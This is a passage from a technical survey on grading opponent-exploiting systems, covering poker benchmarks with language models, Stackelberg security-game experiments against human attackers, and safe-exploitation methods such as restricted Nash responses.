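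An opponent who knows that the system looks for habits can pretend to have one. Suppose the opponent in the bluffing game deliberately folds 60% of the time. The opponent loses nothing by this while the system plays the equilibrium strategy and gathers data, because the system still averages 25 a hand. When the system starts bluffing with every losing hand, its average rises to 30. The opponent then begins to call every bet, and the system's average falls to 0. Each of these hands gains the opponent 25 relative to the game value, which makes up for five hands in which the system averaged 30.

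If the system profits for 100 hands and then takes 50 hands to notice the change, it gains 500 and loses 1,250. A judge who sees only the first 100 hands will reward the system for taking the bait. A judge who sees the whole match would see a net loss of 750, but the opponent may wait to change strategy until the evaluation is over. The opponent can also set the bait when the stakes are low and call when they are high.

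More records of the same kind won't help, because the opponent produced them to mislead. The judge has to ask what the opponent wants and whether it knows someone is studying it, which leads back to Myerson's problem. Some methods cap the loss from a wrong model, but the judge can't use them to determine whether a weakness is genuine.

### Grading by winnings

The simplest grade is the amount the system wins against its real opponents. It requires no model of them, but it takes a long time to become reliable.

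In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven language models played no-limit hold'em at one table, in 50 sessions of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips, with a 95% confidence interval from 6,720 to 26,351. Kimi K2 lost 12,558, and its interval lies entirely below zero. The intervals for the other five models all include zero, so 1,000 hands were not enough to tell whether any of them was winning or losing.

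Winnings are also a poor guide to why a player won. More than a fifth of Claude's total came from a single session. In that session's decisive hand, Claude raised partly because, according to its notes, Grok 4 folds to such raises. Grok folded, but GPT-5.4 unexpectedly bet all its chips and lost the pot to Claude. The result depended on much more than whether Claude had judged Grok correctly.

### Grading against scripted opponents

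Judges don't have to guess about the opponents if they write the opponents' strategies themselves. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes a poker program that reads a record of its earlier hands against the current opponent. The program trained against earlier versions of itself and scripted opponents, including a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time in Leduc hold'em and a "calling station" that always calls.

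Murgoci and colleagues tested the program in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, against the scripts from training and new ones. They also tested the same trained program with the record of earlier hands hidden. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand. The last column gives the most any player could win from each opponent, averaged across opponents.

| Opponents | Equilibrium strategy | Program, record hidden | Program with record | Best response |
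|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The record roughly doubled the program's winnings in Leduc hold'em, even against new opponents. Without the record, the program did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents, although Murgoci and colleagues describe its results as noticeably above equilibrium against both groups of Leduc opponents. With the record, it won about 72% of the maximum from the training opponents and 60% from the new ones.

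To calculate that maximum, Murgoci and colleagues used each opponent's complete table of probabilities, including its replies in situations the program might never reach. The program could also play as many practice hands as its training required. A judge in the field has neither the complete table nor as many hands as training would require.

None of the scripted opponents responds to what the program does. One new opponent in Kuhn poker alternates between a maniac and a player who always folds, but it switches every 50 hands however the program plays. Murgoci and colleagues put the most anyone can win from it at 0.333. But they give 0.25 for the maniac alone and 1 for the folder alone, so a player who always knew which style was in use could average 0.625. Even with all the opponent's probabilities written down, the grade depends on whether the judge expects the system to notice the switch.

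Another opponent, Trap, never opens the betting when it holds a king, the best card in Kuhn poker, but calls if the other player bets. It feigns weakness within a single hand, and a program can learn this because Trap does it every time. The experiments don't include an opponent that feigns a habit over many hands and then drops it.

Murgoci and colleagues also report that the program nearly breaks even against an equilibrium strategy. As with the GTO Wizard Benchmark, this result cannot show how much the program would lose to an opponent who studied it.

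### How the choice of scripts affects the result

Caen and colleagues made their opponents by taking an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em and changing the probabilities only where it mixes between actions. The opponents therefore choose actions at the wrong frequencies but make few expected-value mistakes. The equilibrium strategy won almost nothing on average against the 12 test opponents. Against the cruder opponents in the AlphaExploitem experiments, it won around half a big blind per hand. Researchers largely determine how well equilibrium play does when they write the opponents' scripts.

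StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand over equilibrium play. About two thirds of this came from the most reckless of the 12 opponents, and the average gain against the other 11 was about 0.04. StratFormer also lost 0.05 a hand to the equilibrium strategy.

The grade used in training shows how much the judge knew. At each decision, the software rewarded StratFormer partly for copying the equilibrium strategy and partly for choosing the best response. The weight on the equilibrium strategy was

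λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds a hand. At an exploitability of 0.40 or more, only the best response counted. To calculate the grade, the software needed the opponent's exact exploitability and the exact best response to it, so a judge who doesn't know the opponent's strategy could not use this formula.

StratFormer still did badly against one mild opponent who calls too often, earning 0.171 less a hand than equilibrium play would have. Caen and colleagues think it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds. StratFormer had become fairly good at predicting opponents during training, as the typical probability it gave to the action an opponent took rose from one third, a pure guess among three actions, to about 55%. Caen and colleagues conclude that the program must also learn how to use accurate predictions. A judge who tests only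 the predictions would miss this failure.

### Grading with a model fitted to records

Outside the laboratory, a judge can fit an opponent model to records of past play. But if the system trained against the same model, it may have learned to exploit the model's errors, as BRBot apparently did in Diplomacy, and the judge will then give it full credit for exploiting them. Fitting the judge's model to separate records reduces this risk, but the two sets of records may still be missing the same situations.

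Observed frequencies are unreliable when the judge has few records. One remedy, suggested by Harsanyi's advice to use game theory as a guide, is to start from the equilibrium folding rate and move away from it as evidence accumulates. For example, the judge might begin as if the opponent had already faced 20 bets and folded to 10. If the opponent then folds to six of the next ten, the estimate is 16/30, or about 0.53. At that rate the bluff is worth about 6.7, compared with 20 at the raw rate of 0.6. After 60 folds in 100 bets, the estimate would be 70/120, or about 0.58, and the bluff would be worth about 16.7.

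The choice of 20 imaginary bets is a judgement about how close to equilibrium people usually play. Kadane and Larkey would say that no principle of rationality dictates that number. The judge could base the number on records of many other opponents, if they exist. But this method still assumes the opponent has a fixed habit, so a patient opponent can mislead the judge.

### Grading by the system's own account

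The easiest way for a judge to learn about the opponent is to ask the system for its view of them and its reasons for acting as it did. But if the judge grades a bluff using the system's own estimate that the opponent folds 60% of the time, the system has effectively graded itself. Even a system that reports its estimates honestly will justify bad bluffs if it overestimates how often people fold.

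Singla and colleagues score language models on how well they read their opponents. Half of the score measures how much a model's mix of actions differs from one opponent to another. For the other half, three language models rate samples of the model's written reasoning. They give 0 if the reasoning mentions no opponent, 1 for a general remark about one, and 2 for naming a specific tendency and adjusting to it. The raters come from different model families than the player and see only the reasoning, the betting round and the action. Grok 4 got the highest score, 0.46 out of 1.

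Neither half tests whether the player is right about the opponent. Suppose a model faces one opponent who folds 60% of the time and another who folds 40%. With losing hands, it bluffs 80% of the time against the first and 20% against the second. If it meets both equally often, it earns an average of 6 per losing hand at the stakes used earlier. A model that does the reverse loses 6 on average, but both models get about 0.28 out of 1 for adapting to their opponents because the measure of difference is symmetric. If their explanations are equally specific, their total scores are the same.

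The prompt also gives the models statistics on how often each opponent plays a hand and raises, so a model can sound observant by repeating them.

A good explanation does little to prove that a model has read its opponent correctly. In one hand that Singla and colleagues use as an example of a top-rated read, Grok 4 held an ace and an eight without a pair. It bet twice, reasoning that DeepSeek V3.1 was cautious and would fold to repeated bets. DeepSeek folded a king and a jack, also without a pair. Grok's ace was ahead at that point, so its supposed bluff made a worse hand fold. A single fold is also very weak evidence of how often DeepSeek folds.

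People can misjudge an explanation even when they can see all the cards. In another example, Kimi K2 said it had a flush, which is five cards of the same suit. Singla and colleagues call this a hallucination, but they list two hearts in Kimi's hand and three on the table, so Kimi was right. The software had recorded every player's cards, including folded hands. A judge in a real game would not have that record, and a claim about an opponent's habits is harder to check than one about visible cards.

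A judge can make better use of the system's account by asking for predictions before the opponent acts. If the system says that the opponent will fold with probability g, the judge can deduct (g − 1)² when the opponent folds and g² otherwise. The average deduction is smallest when g is the true probability, so a system that aims only to minimize it has no reason to exaggerate. Against an opponent who folds 40% of the time, the average deduction per bet is 0.28 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.24 for a prediction of 0.4. The judge needs about 90 bets to tell these two predictions apart with 95% confidence. The score covers only the bets that the system chooses to make, so the judge still learns nothing about how the opponent would have responded to other bets.

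## Human attackers as a test of both standards

Researchers who study security patrols have compared the two standards directly. They computed one patrol from equilibrium theory and another from records of how people attack, then paid participants to attack both.

### Patrols and an attacker who watches them

In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender has more targets than guards, so she places the guards at random, with a set probability of covering each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then attacks one target without knowing where the guards are that day. Los Angeles International Airport has used a program based on this model to schedule security staff since August 2007, as Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010). *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes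 using the same model to audit AI systems.

Suppose one guard has to cover two targets with these payoffs:

| Target | Attacker, no guard | Attacker, guard present | Defender, no guard | Defender, guard present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −3 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −3 | −4 | +1 |

If the guard covers A with probability x and B otherwise, the attacker expects 3 − 5x from attacking A and 5x − 3 from attacking B. The defender expects 5x − 3 if the attacker chooses A and 1 − 5x if the attacker chooses B.

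Against a perfectly rational attacker, the defender should guard A as much as she can without making B the better target for him. That gives x = 0.6, where both targets are worth 0 to him. The theory assumes that he then attacks A, which gives her a payoff of 0, since she could make him prefer A by guarding it very slightly less. But if he attacks B instead, she loses 2.

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, an attacker's mistakes can hurt a defender who plays her equilibrium strategy. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where the defender loses only what the attacker gains. Playing the optimal commitment instead does not solve the problem. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a condition on how guards can be scheduled, the defender's optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy.

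### Defenders for imperfect attackers

The *equilibrium defender* plays the 60% patrol. In the experiments, a program called DOBSS computes her strategy. The most cautious alternative is the *maximin defender*, who maximizes her guaranteed payoff. She guards A 40% of the time and gets −1 whichever target the attacker chooses.

A program called MATCH computes a patrol between these two. If the attacker departs from his best target, the defender can lose at most β times as much as he does. With β = 0, MATCH gives the maximin guarantee, and with a very large β it gives the equilibrium patrol. With β = 1, the defender in the example guards A half the time. If the attacker then chooses B instead of A, he and the defender each lose 1.

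MATCH needs no data about attackers. The other approach is to predict what they will do. In the *quantal response* model, people choose better targets more often but not always:

probability of attacking target i = e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ)

Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, and the sum runs over all targets. λ measures how reliably he picks the better target. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target. At λ = 1, he is about 2.7 times as likely to attack one target as another whose expected payoff is one point lower.

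| Defender | Share of time guarding A | Payoff against a perfectly rational attacker | Payoff against an attacker with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 60% | 0 | −1 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −0.77 |
| Maximin | 40% | −1 | −1 |

A defender who knew that λ was 1 would guard A about 51% of the time and do almost exactly as well as MATCH. In larger games the two approaches can produce quite different patrols.

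The subjective-utility version, SUQR, drops the assumption that people calculate expected payoffs. It replaces Uᵢ with a weighted sum:

w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × (reward if unguarded) + w₃ × (penalty if guarded)

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, estimated the weights at −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, raising the chance that a target is guarded by ten percentage points cuts the odds that it is attacked rather than another target by about 63%, and an extra point of reward raises those odds by about 45%.

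### One attack at a time

Most of the experiments use a game modeled on the airport's eight terminals. Participants see the payoffs for each of eight targets and the probability that one of three guards covers it, then choose a target to attack. They earn more money if they choose well. The researchers score each choice by the defender's expected payoff, so the random placement of the guards adds no noise to the scores.

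In a 2010 study, Pita and colleagues had 218 people play 2,960 games as attackers and varied how much they could observe. The study compared the equilibrium defender with COBRA, a program that allows for attackers who choose any target nearly as good as their best one and for attackers who have seen few patrols. In one payoff structure, when attackers could see the guards' probabilities, the equilibrium defender averaged −2.19 and a version of COBRA averaged −0.33.

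Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues then introduced a quantal-response defender in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011). Their extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), had 80 to 91 online workers play each game. The quantal-response defender significantly outperformed the maximin defender in all seven payoff structures, the equilibrium defender in six and COBRA in five. Estimates of λ from two groups of people, 0.76 and 0.55, produced about equally good patrols.

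The model still had a weakness, which Yang and colleagues showed by testing a version with an extra term for the attraction of the least guarded target, borrowed from an existing theory of choice. The two versions did about equally well in the first seven payoff structures, so the researchers chose four more in which the two versions' patrols differed widely. In two of these, the original version put the fewest guards on a target where the defender would lose at least 6 points if an attack succeeded. More than 10% of participants attacked that target, but nobody attacked it under the new version's patrol. The new version did significantly better in these two structures. In the other two, the defender would lose only 1 point from a successful attack on the least guarded target, and there was no clear difference between the versions.

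In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH against the quantal-response defender in 8,823 games with 363 people. In 2013, Nguyen and colleagues tested a SUQR defender against MATCH in 11,102 games with 547 people. The table shows the number of payoff structures in which one defender did significantly better.

| First defender against second | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
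|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH against quantal response | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR against MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR against an improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR against MATCH, expert attackers | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR against equilibrium, expert attackers | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| SUQR against MATCH, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| The same, after refitting SUQR | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The quantal-response defender lost to MATCH largely because its model of the attackers was wrong. The model's predictions failed a statistical test in 83 of the 100 payoff structures. When Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 of the structures where MATCH had won, MATCH still did significantly better in eight, and there was no clear difference in the other seven.

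In a test on 100 payoff structures, SUQR's predictions were consistent with people's choices in 51%, compared with 8% for quantal response. A model that is wrong about half of the time can evidently still produce better patrols than a method that uses no model.

The improved MATCH used SUQR's weights to judge which targets attract people and to choose β. Most of SUQR's advantage then disappeared, so the attack data may have mattered more than the choice between modeling and robustness.

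The expert attackers were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. But the equilibrium defender, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, still did worse against them than the SUQR defender in all 22 payoff structures, and significantly worse in 19. The SUQR defender used weights learned from online workers, so a model of those workers gave useful predictions about a very different population.

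These tallies probably exaggerate how much the choice of defender matters in a typical game, because Nguyen and colleagues picked payoff structures in which the candidate patrols differed substantially. Another reason for caution is that the researchers' own new method won in each of these studies, and Milind Tambe co-wrote all of them. Replications by researchers with no favoured method would be more convincing.

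### When attackers return

Poachers set snares repeatedly and learn from the results. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers in a park of 25 cells guarded by nine rangers. Each group played five rounds over several weeks against one type of defender. On average, 38 people per group completed all five. The defender used the maximin patrol in round 1, then refitted its model to all the attacks so far before each later round.

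The first fit of the ordinary SUQR model, using data from 48 people in one park, gave the probability of a guard an implausible weight of +2.876, as if poachers were attracted to rangers. The best patrol against such poachers never varies and would leave 16 cells permanently unguarded. Kar and colleagues therefore added to every model a curve for how people perceive probabilities, then tested the resulting patrols.

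Even with this correction, every fitted defender except the researchers' new one, SHARP, did significantly worse than the maximin defender in round 2. In one park, the SUQR defender averaged −5.26, the maximin defender −0.18 and SHARP −0.10. In another park, the SUQR defender did better than the maximin defender in later rounds, but needed all five rounds to make up its early losses. In the single-attack experiments of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the maximin defender had done worse than the quantal-response defender every time.

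Kar and colleagues say that the fitted defenders were limited more by the variety of their data than by the amount. People facing one patrol see only a few combinations of animals, distance and ranger coverage, so the model has to extrapolate to the rest. A new patrol then presents poachers with combinations missing from the data.

The attackers also changed their behavior between rounds. After a successful attack, about 75% of people chose a similar target in the next round, compared with about 52% after a failure. SHARP adjusts its predictions for these successes and failures, applies the adjustment to similar cells, and relies on it less in early rounds. SHARP did better than the other defenders throughout, but five rounds with volunteers cannot show whether it would keep up with poachers who have years to adapt.

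### Patrols in the field

Rangers tested PAWS, a patrol-planning program for wildlife protection, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in April 2014. Its original version used a form of SUQR that allows for different kinds of poacher. In Kar and colleagues' experiments, the defender based on that form did worst over the five rounds. The research group later tested SHARP with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, but this experiment too used human subjects and did not measure poaching.

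Other agencies have used such patrols for longer. An and Tambe (2012) report that the US Coast Guard has used quantal-response patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Kim and colleagues say that deployments of security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. That figure doesn't show how many attacks the patrols prevented, or whether a different defender would have prevented more.

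To find that out, a judge needs comparable control areas that keep the old patrols or use a rival method. Suppose rangers find 20 snares a month before a new program and 30 afterwards. Poachers may have set 100 snares in both months, and the rangers found 30% of them instead of 20%. Or poachers may have set 150 in the second month, and the rangers still found 20%. A fall in the count is just as ambiguous, because the poachers may have moved to a place the rangers don't search. The judge could assign the patrol methods to areas at random and have a separate team search every area equally thoroughly.

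Airports present a harder problem. Attacks are so rare that a year without one is consistent with every defender described here.

### What a judge would have needed in advance

Without attack data, the equilibrium standard puts the equilibrium defender first. Against people, that was usually the wrong ranking.

Testing the patrols directly takes a fair number of attacks even in a tiny game. In the two-target example, MATCH earns about 0.23 more per attack than the equilibrium defender if λ is 1. A judge would need about 90 attacks on each patrol for a difference of that size to be significant at the 95% level, and about 180 on each to detect it four times out of five. Testing several candidate patrols in a park with 25 cells would probably take many more.

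Records of attacks on an old patrol cannot directly substitute for attacks on a new one, because the new patrol changes which targets look attractive. The judge has to use a model to predict the new attacks, and the model needs data from varied patrols. Nguyen and colleagues learned their original weights from about 330 choices, made by 33 people who each played ten different games. Those weights were enough to beat MATCH with eight targets. With 24 targets, the same weights gave a smaller advantage, which grew after the researchers refitted them to 388 attacks in the larger game. The 48 attacks in Kar and colleagues' first round were all against a single patrol, and fitting a model to them gave the wrong sign for the effect of a guard.

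How the judge fits the attacker model also matters. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) reanalyses Nguyen and colleagues' data, which contain 30 to 45 attacks per game. With two training games of 24 targets each, a conventional method that fits the model first and then plans the patrol barely beat guarding every target equally. Fitting the model to maximise the resulting patrol's payoff worked better. In games with eight targets, this second method's advantage over the conventional one peaked at 33% with 20 training games (600 to 900 attacks), but it had no advantage with fewer than ten.

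The attackers' behaviour must also stay stable enough for old data to apply. It differed only moderately between online workers and intelligence experts, and the SUQR defender still outperformed MATCH, though by a smaller margin. Across payoff structures, however, the re-estimated λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. Some of that spread is probably sampling error, since each estimate used fewer than 100 choices, but a judge could not safely have applied the value from one game to a new one.

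For a single attack, a judge with a few hundred varied records could reasonably have ranked SUQR above MATCH and both above the equilibrium defender. For repeated attacks, the judge would also have needed to follow the same attackers over several rounds to learn how they respond to success and failure. In a wildlife park each round can last weeks or months, so poachers would be killing animals while the judge collected the data.

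## Allowing exploitation within a limit on losses

In the patrol experiments, the equilibrium defender usually did worse than a defender with a decent model of the attackers, but a defender with a bad model could do worse than one with no model. Several researchers have proposed standards that reward using a model but limit how much a player can lose by relying on a bad one.

### A target class and a floor

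Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set requirements for a program that learns while playing the same two-player game many times. They point to rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where the winners exploit other players' habits without becoming exploitable themselves.

The criteria start from a chosen target class of opponents. Against a member of that class, the program's average payoff must come within ε of what a best response would earn. Against any other opponent, the average may fall at most ε below the maximin payoff, which is the game value in a zero-sum game. When two copies of the program play each other, they must do about as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The program must meet each requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε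 and 1/δ.

Powers and Shoham then present a program that meets these criteria when the target class is opponents who use the same probabilities in every round. After an exploration period, the program compares the opponent's early moves with the recent ones. If they look alike, it plays a best response to the opponent's past moves. Whenever its recent average drops below the floor, it switches to the maximin strategy for a while. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the permitted shortfall ε takes eight times as many. In tournaments of 200,000 rounds over many kinds of game, it earned the most against every opponent except a copy of itself. But only the last 20,000 rounds counted, so the scores exclude any losses while it was learning.

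Such a floor would have helped the bettor who fell for a feigned weakness in the earlier example. That bettor gained 500 and then lost 25 a hand for 50 hands. A bettor who returned to equilibrium play once the average fell to the game value would have stopped after 20 of those hands and broken even. In practice, luck would make the average noisy. The floor also applies only to the long run, so a system can meet it and still play some very exploitable strategies. A stricter judge can set a loss budget, which limits the exploitability of every strategy the system plays.

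### The best use of a loss budget

Suppose the opponent again plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, and the judge allows an exploitability of up to 1/3. Another strategy with the same worst-case loss gains twice as much as the obvious one, which is to play paper one third of the time and choose uniformly among all three moves otherwise.

| Strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average against this opponent |
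|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper ⅓ of the time, uniform otherwise | +⅓ | 0 | −⅓ | 1/12 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ⅔, scissors 0 | +⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ | 1/6 |
| Always paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1/4 |

The simple mixture loses the maximum allowed against scissors but nothing against paper. The better strategy loses 1/3 against both but wins twice as much against rock, which this opponent plays most often.

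For any exploitability budget b up to 1/3, the best possible gain here is b/2, which reaches 1/6 at b = 1/3. Beyond that point, each extra unit of exploitability adds only 1/8 to the best possible gain. A strategy with one third of always-paper's exploitability can therefore earn two thirds of its gain.

### Restricted Nash response

Poker is too large for anyone to find the best strategy within a limit on losses by inspecting a four-row table. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) showed how to find such strategies with an ordinary equilibrium solver. The method starts with a model of the opponent and modifies the game. Before each hand, a hidden coin flip determines whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability p, or may play freely. The solver computes an equilibrium of this modified game, and the player's strategy in that equilibrium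 is called the *restricted Nash response*.

When the opponent is free, it does as much damage as it can. The response σ therefore maximises

p × u(σ, model) − (1 − p) × exploitability(σ)

No strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response, because it would then have a higher total. So if the model is right, a restricted Nash response earns as much against the opponent as any strategy can at its level of exploitability.

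With p = 0.75 and the rock-heavy opponent as the model, uniform play scores 0. The simple mixture scores 0.75 × 1/12 − 0.25 × 1/3, or about −0.02, and always-paper scores about −0.06. Playing rock ⅓ of the time and paper ⅔ of the time scores about +0.04 and is the solution for any p between 2/3 and 8/9. The solution is uniform play when p is below that range and always-paper when p is above it.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em, using models built from records of other poker programs. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, so a player who always folds loses 750. The table compares three ways of playing against a very weak program called A60 and seven stronger ones. For the restricted response, they chose p so that its exploitability was about 100 in a simplified version of the game.

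| Strategy | Against A60 | Against a near-equilibrium program | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted response to the model of A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |

The best response lost to every program except A60. The restricted response gave up most of the winnings against A60 but did far better against the others. It was the most successful of the study's seven restricted responses, each targeting a different program. Three of the seven averaged less than near-equilibrium play, so limiting losses doesn't make it profitable to use a model of the wrong opponent.

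Small errors in the model reduced a restricted response's winnings much less than a best response's. Two of the test programs were nearly identical. Switching from a model of one to a model of the other cut the best response's winnings from 106 to 75, but the restricted response's only from 111 to 105.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

A restricted Nash response relies on the model equally in every situation. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this works badly when data on the opponent is limited. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the player both more exploitable and less successful against the real opponent. Even a million games were useless if the opponent had played them against itself, because they contained nothing about the situations it avoids. In those situations the model assumed the opponent always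 calls, so the response was designed to exploit calls that the real opponent might never make.

Their *data-biased response* sets a separate probability for each situation that the opponent follows the model. If a situation never came up in the records, this probability is zero, and the solver assumes the opponent makes the most damaging reply. One of their formulas sets the probability at n/(s + n), where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. They prove that the resulting strategy is the best one against the least favourable choice of s imaginary observations.

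The judge in the earlier example added 20 imaginary bets and assumed that the opponent had folded to ten of them. A data-biased response with s = 20 also adds 20 imaginary bets, but allows for any number of folds from 0 to 20. After six folds in ten real bets, the opponent's folding rate could be anywhere from 6/30 to 26/30, or 20% to 87%. This range includes the 50% at which a pot-sized bluff breaks even, so the bettor keeps to the equilibrium strategy. After 60 folds in 100 real bets, the range is 50% to 67%, so bluffing with every losing hand breaks even at worst.

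In Johanson and Bowling's tests, a similar rule worked with any amount of data. With a hundred observed games, the player gained almost nothing but became only slightly more exploitable. The rule also made records of the opponent playing against itself useful.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without risking anything overall. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) limits the player's total risk to what it has gained so far from the opponent's mistakes. The paper disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that exploiting an opponent always endangers the game value.

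One version of the rule starts with a balance k of 0. In each round, the player computes a best response to the opponent model. If its exploitability is at most k, the player uses it, and otherwise the player uses an equilibrium strategy. Afterwards the balance changes by

u(player's strategy, opponent's observed play) − v*

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit a round and lose half a point. Each forfeit raises a uniform player's balance by ½. After two forfeits the balance is 1, which covers the exploitability of always-paper. If the player then plays paper and the opponent plays scissors, the balance falls to 0 and the player returns to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the balance rises to 2. Winning a round by luck while playing uniformly adds nothing, because the balance is based on the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's move.

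The player's expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees. But the balance grows only when the opponent makes expected-value mistakes, not frequency mistakes. It therefore stays at 0 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and in the bluffing game, so the player is never allowed to exploit the rock-heavy opponent or one who folds too often.

An older rule by McCracken and Bowling also adds a small allowance in every round, for example 1/t in round t. Over 1,000 rounds the allowances add up to about 7.5, or an average of 0.0075 a round. Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that the rule's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds.

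In large games, a player has only an approximate equilibrium strategy to fall back on, so Jeary and Turrini replace the game value in the account with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. Suppose that strategy is rock 40%, paper 30% and scissors 30%, which loses at most 0.1 a round on average. The player does better than that against the rock-heavy opponent, so the balance grows by an average of 0.1 a round. The worst case for always-paper is 0.9 lower than the starting strategy's, so the balance is large enough to allow it after about nine rounds.

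Under this rule, a player with a worse starting strategy has more freedom to exploit, since it only has to do no worse than before. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes *adaptation safety* on the same reasoning, that strategies in complex games are already exploitable and the usual safety requirement is too strict for them. The rule is reasonable if the starting strategy is close to equilibrium, but it permits almost anything if that strategy is as exploitable as KataGo's. A judge would need an upper bound on the starting strategy's exploitability before giving the system credit for following the rule.

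### Opponents who are not simply adversaries

These methods all depend on the game value, so they don't carry over directly to negotiations or games with several players. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a standard for such games. The player assumes that each opponent acts in its own interest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries to harm the player as much as possible. An opponent may behave harmfully without malice, because it has a different view of the payoffs or is following a different equilibrium.

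In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for a narrow bridge, and each can swerve or go straight. Ganzfried gives both drivers 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. Swerving 90% of the time remains the right strategy if ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the other driver goes straight too often, and the player should always swerve.

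The judge can also replace the harmful behaviour with an opponent model, which turns the method into a version of restricted Nash response for games that aren't zero-sum. But ε is a probability, so it does not cap the player's losses. With ε at 0.05, the recommended strategy in Chicken loses an average of 1.9 to a driver who always goes straight, while a player who always swerves never loses more than 1. Damer and Gini address this in two-player games by adding a separate safety margin for the worst case. Finding a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

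### Certifying each exploit before using it

All of these methods restrict how the system builds its strategy. The safety of some also depends on what the system believes about the opponent. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, for instance, describes a method that is safe only if the opponent's true strategy belongs to a set of candidates, which it does with high probability. Li and Huang instead check the finished strategy. Their program plays many hands against an unknown opponent and adjusts its strategy in four steps:

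1. *Detect.* The program groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action in them. In Leduc hold'em it tracks 30 such frequencies. It treats one as a weakness only when the whole confidence interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against an opponent with fixed habits, the chance of even one false alarm in a match is at most about 5%.
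2. *Model.* It assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. If the equilibrium frequency of a raise is 30% and the interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model raises 15 points more often than equilibrium.
3. *Solve.* It computes a restricted response to this model, much like Johanson and Bowling's, with a weight between 0 and 0.9.
4. *Certify.* It computes the exact exploitability of the complete strategy. If this is within the loss budget, the program plays the strategy without any further change. If not, it discards the strategy and uses a lower weight or one it has already certified.

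The program repeats these steps at six points in an 800-hand match and raises the weight by at most two levels each time.

Li and Huang tested it in Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half of the 24 scripted opponents played an equilibrium strategy apart from one or two blunders, such as folding the best hand. The other half deviated slightly at every decision. The rival "gate" method plays the equilibrium strategy, tests a suspected weakness on a tenth of the hands, and switches to a full best response once its winnings show that this is profitable. The simple mixture plays a best response to the model half the time. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

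| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 of 24 | about 0 |
| Gate | 0.034 | 11 | not certified |
| Restricted response, fixed weight of 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Perfect exploiter | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |

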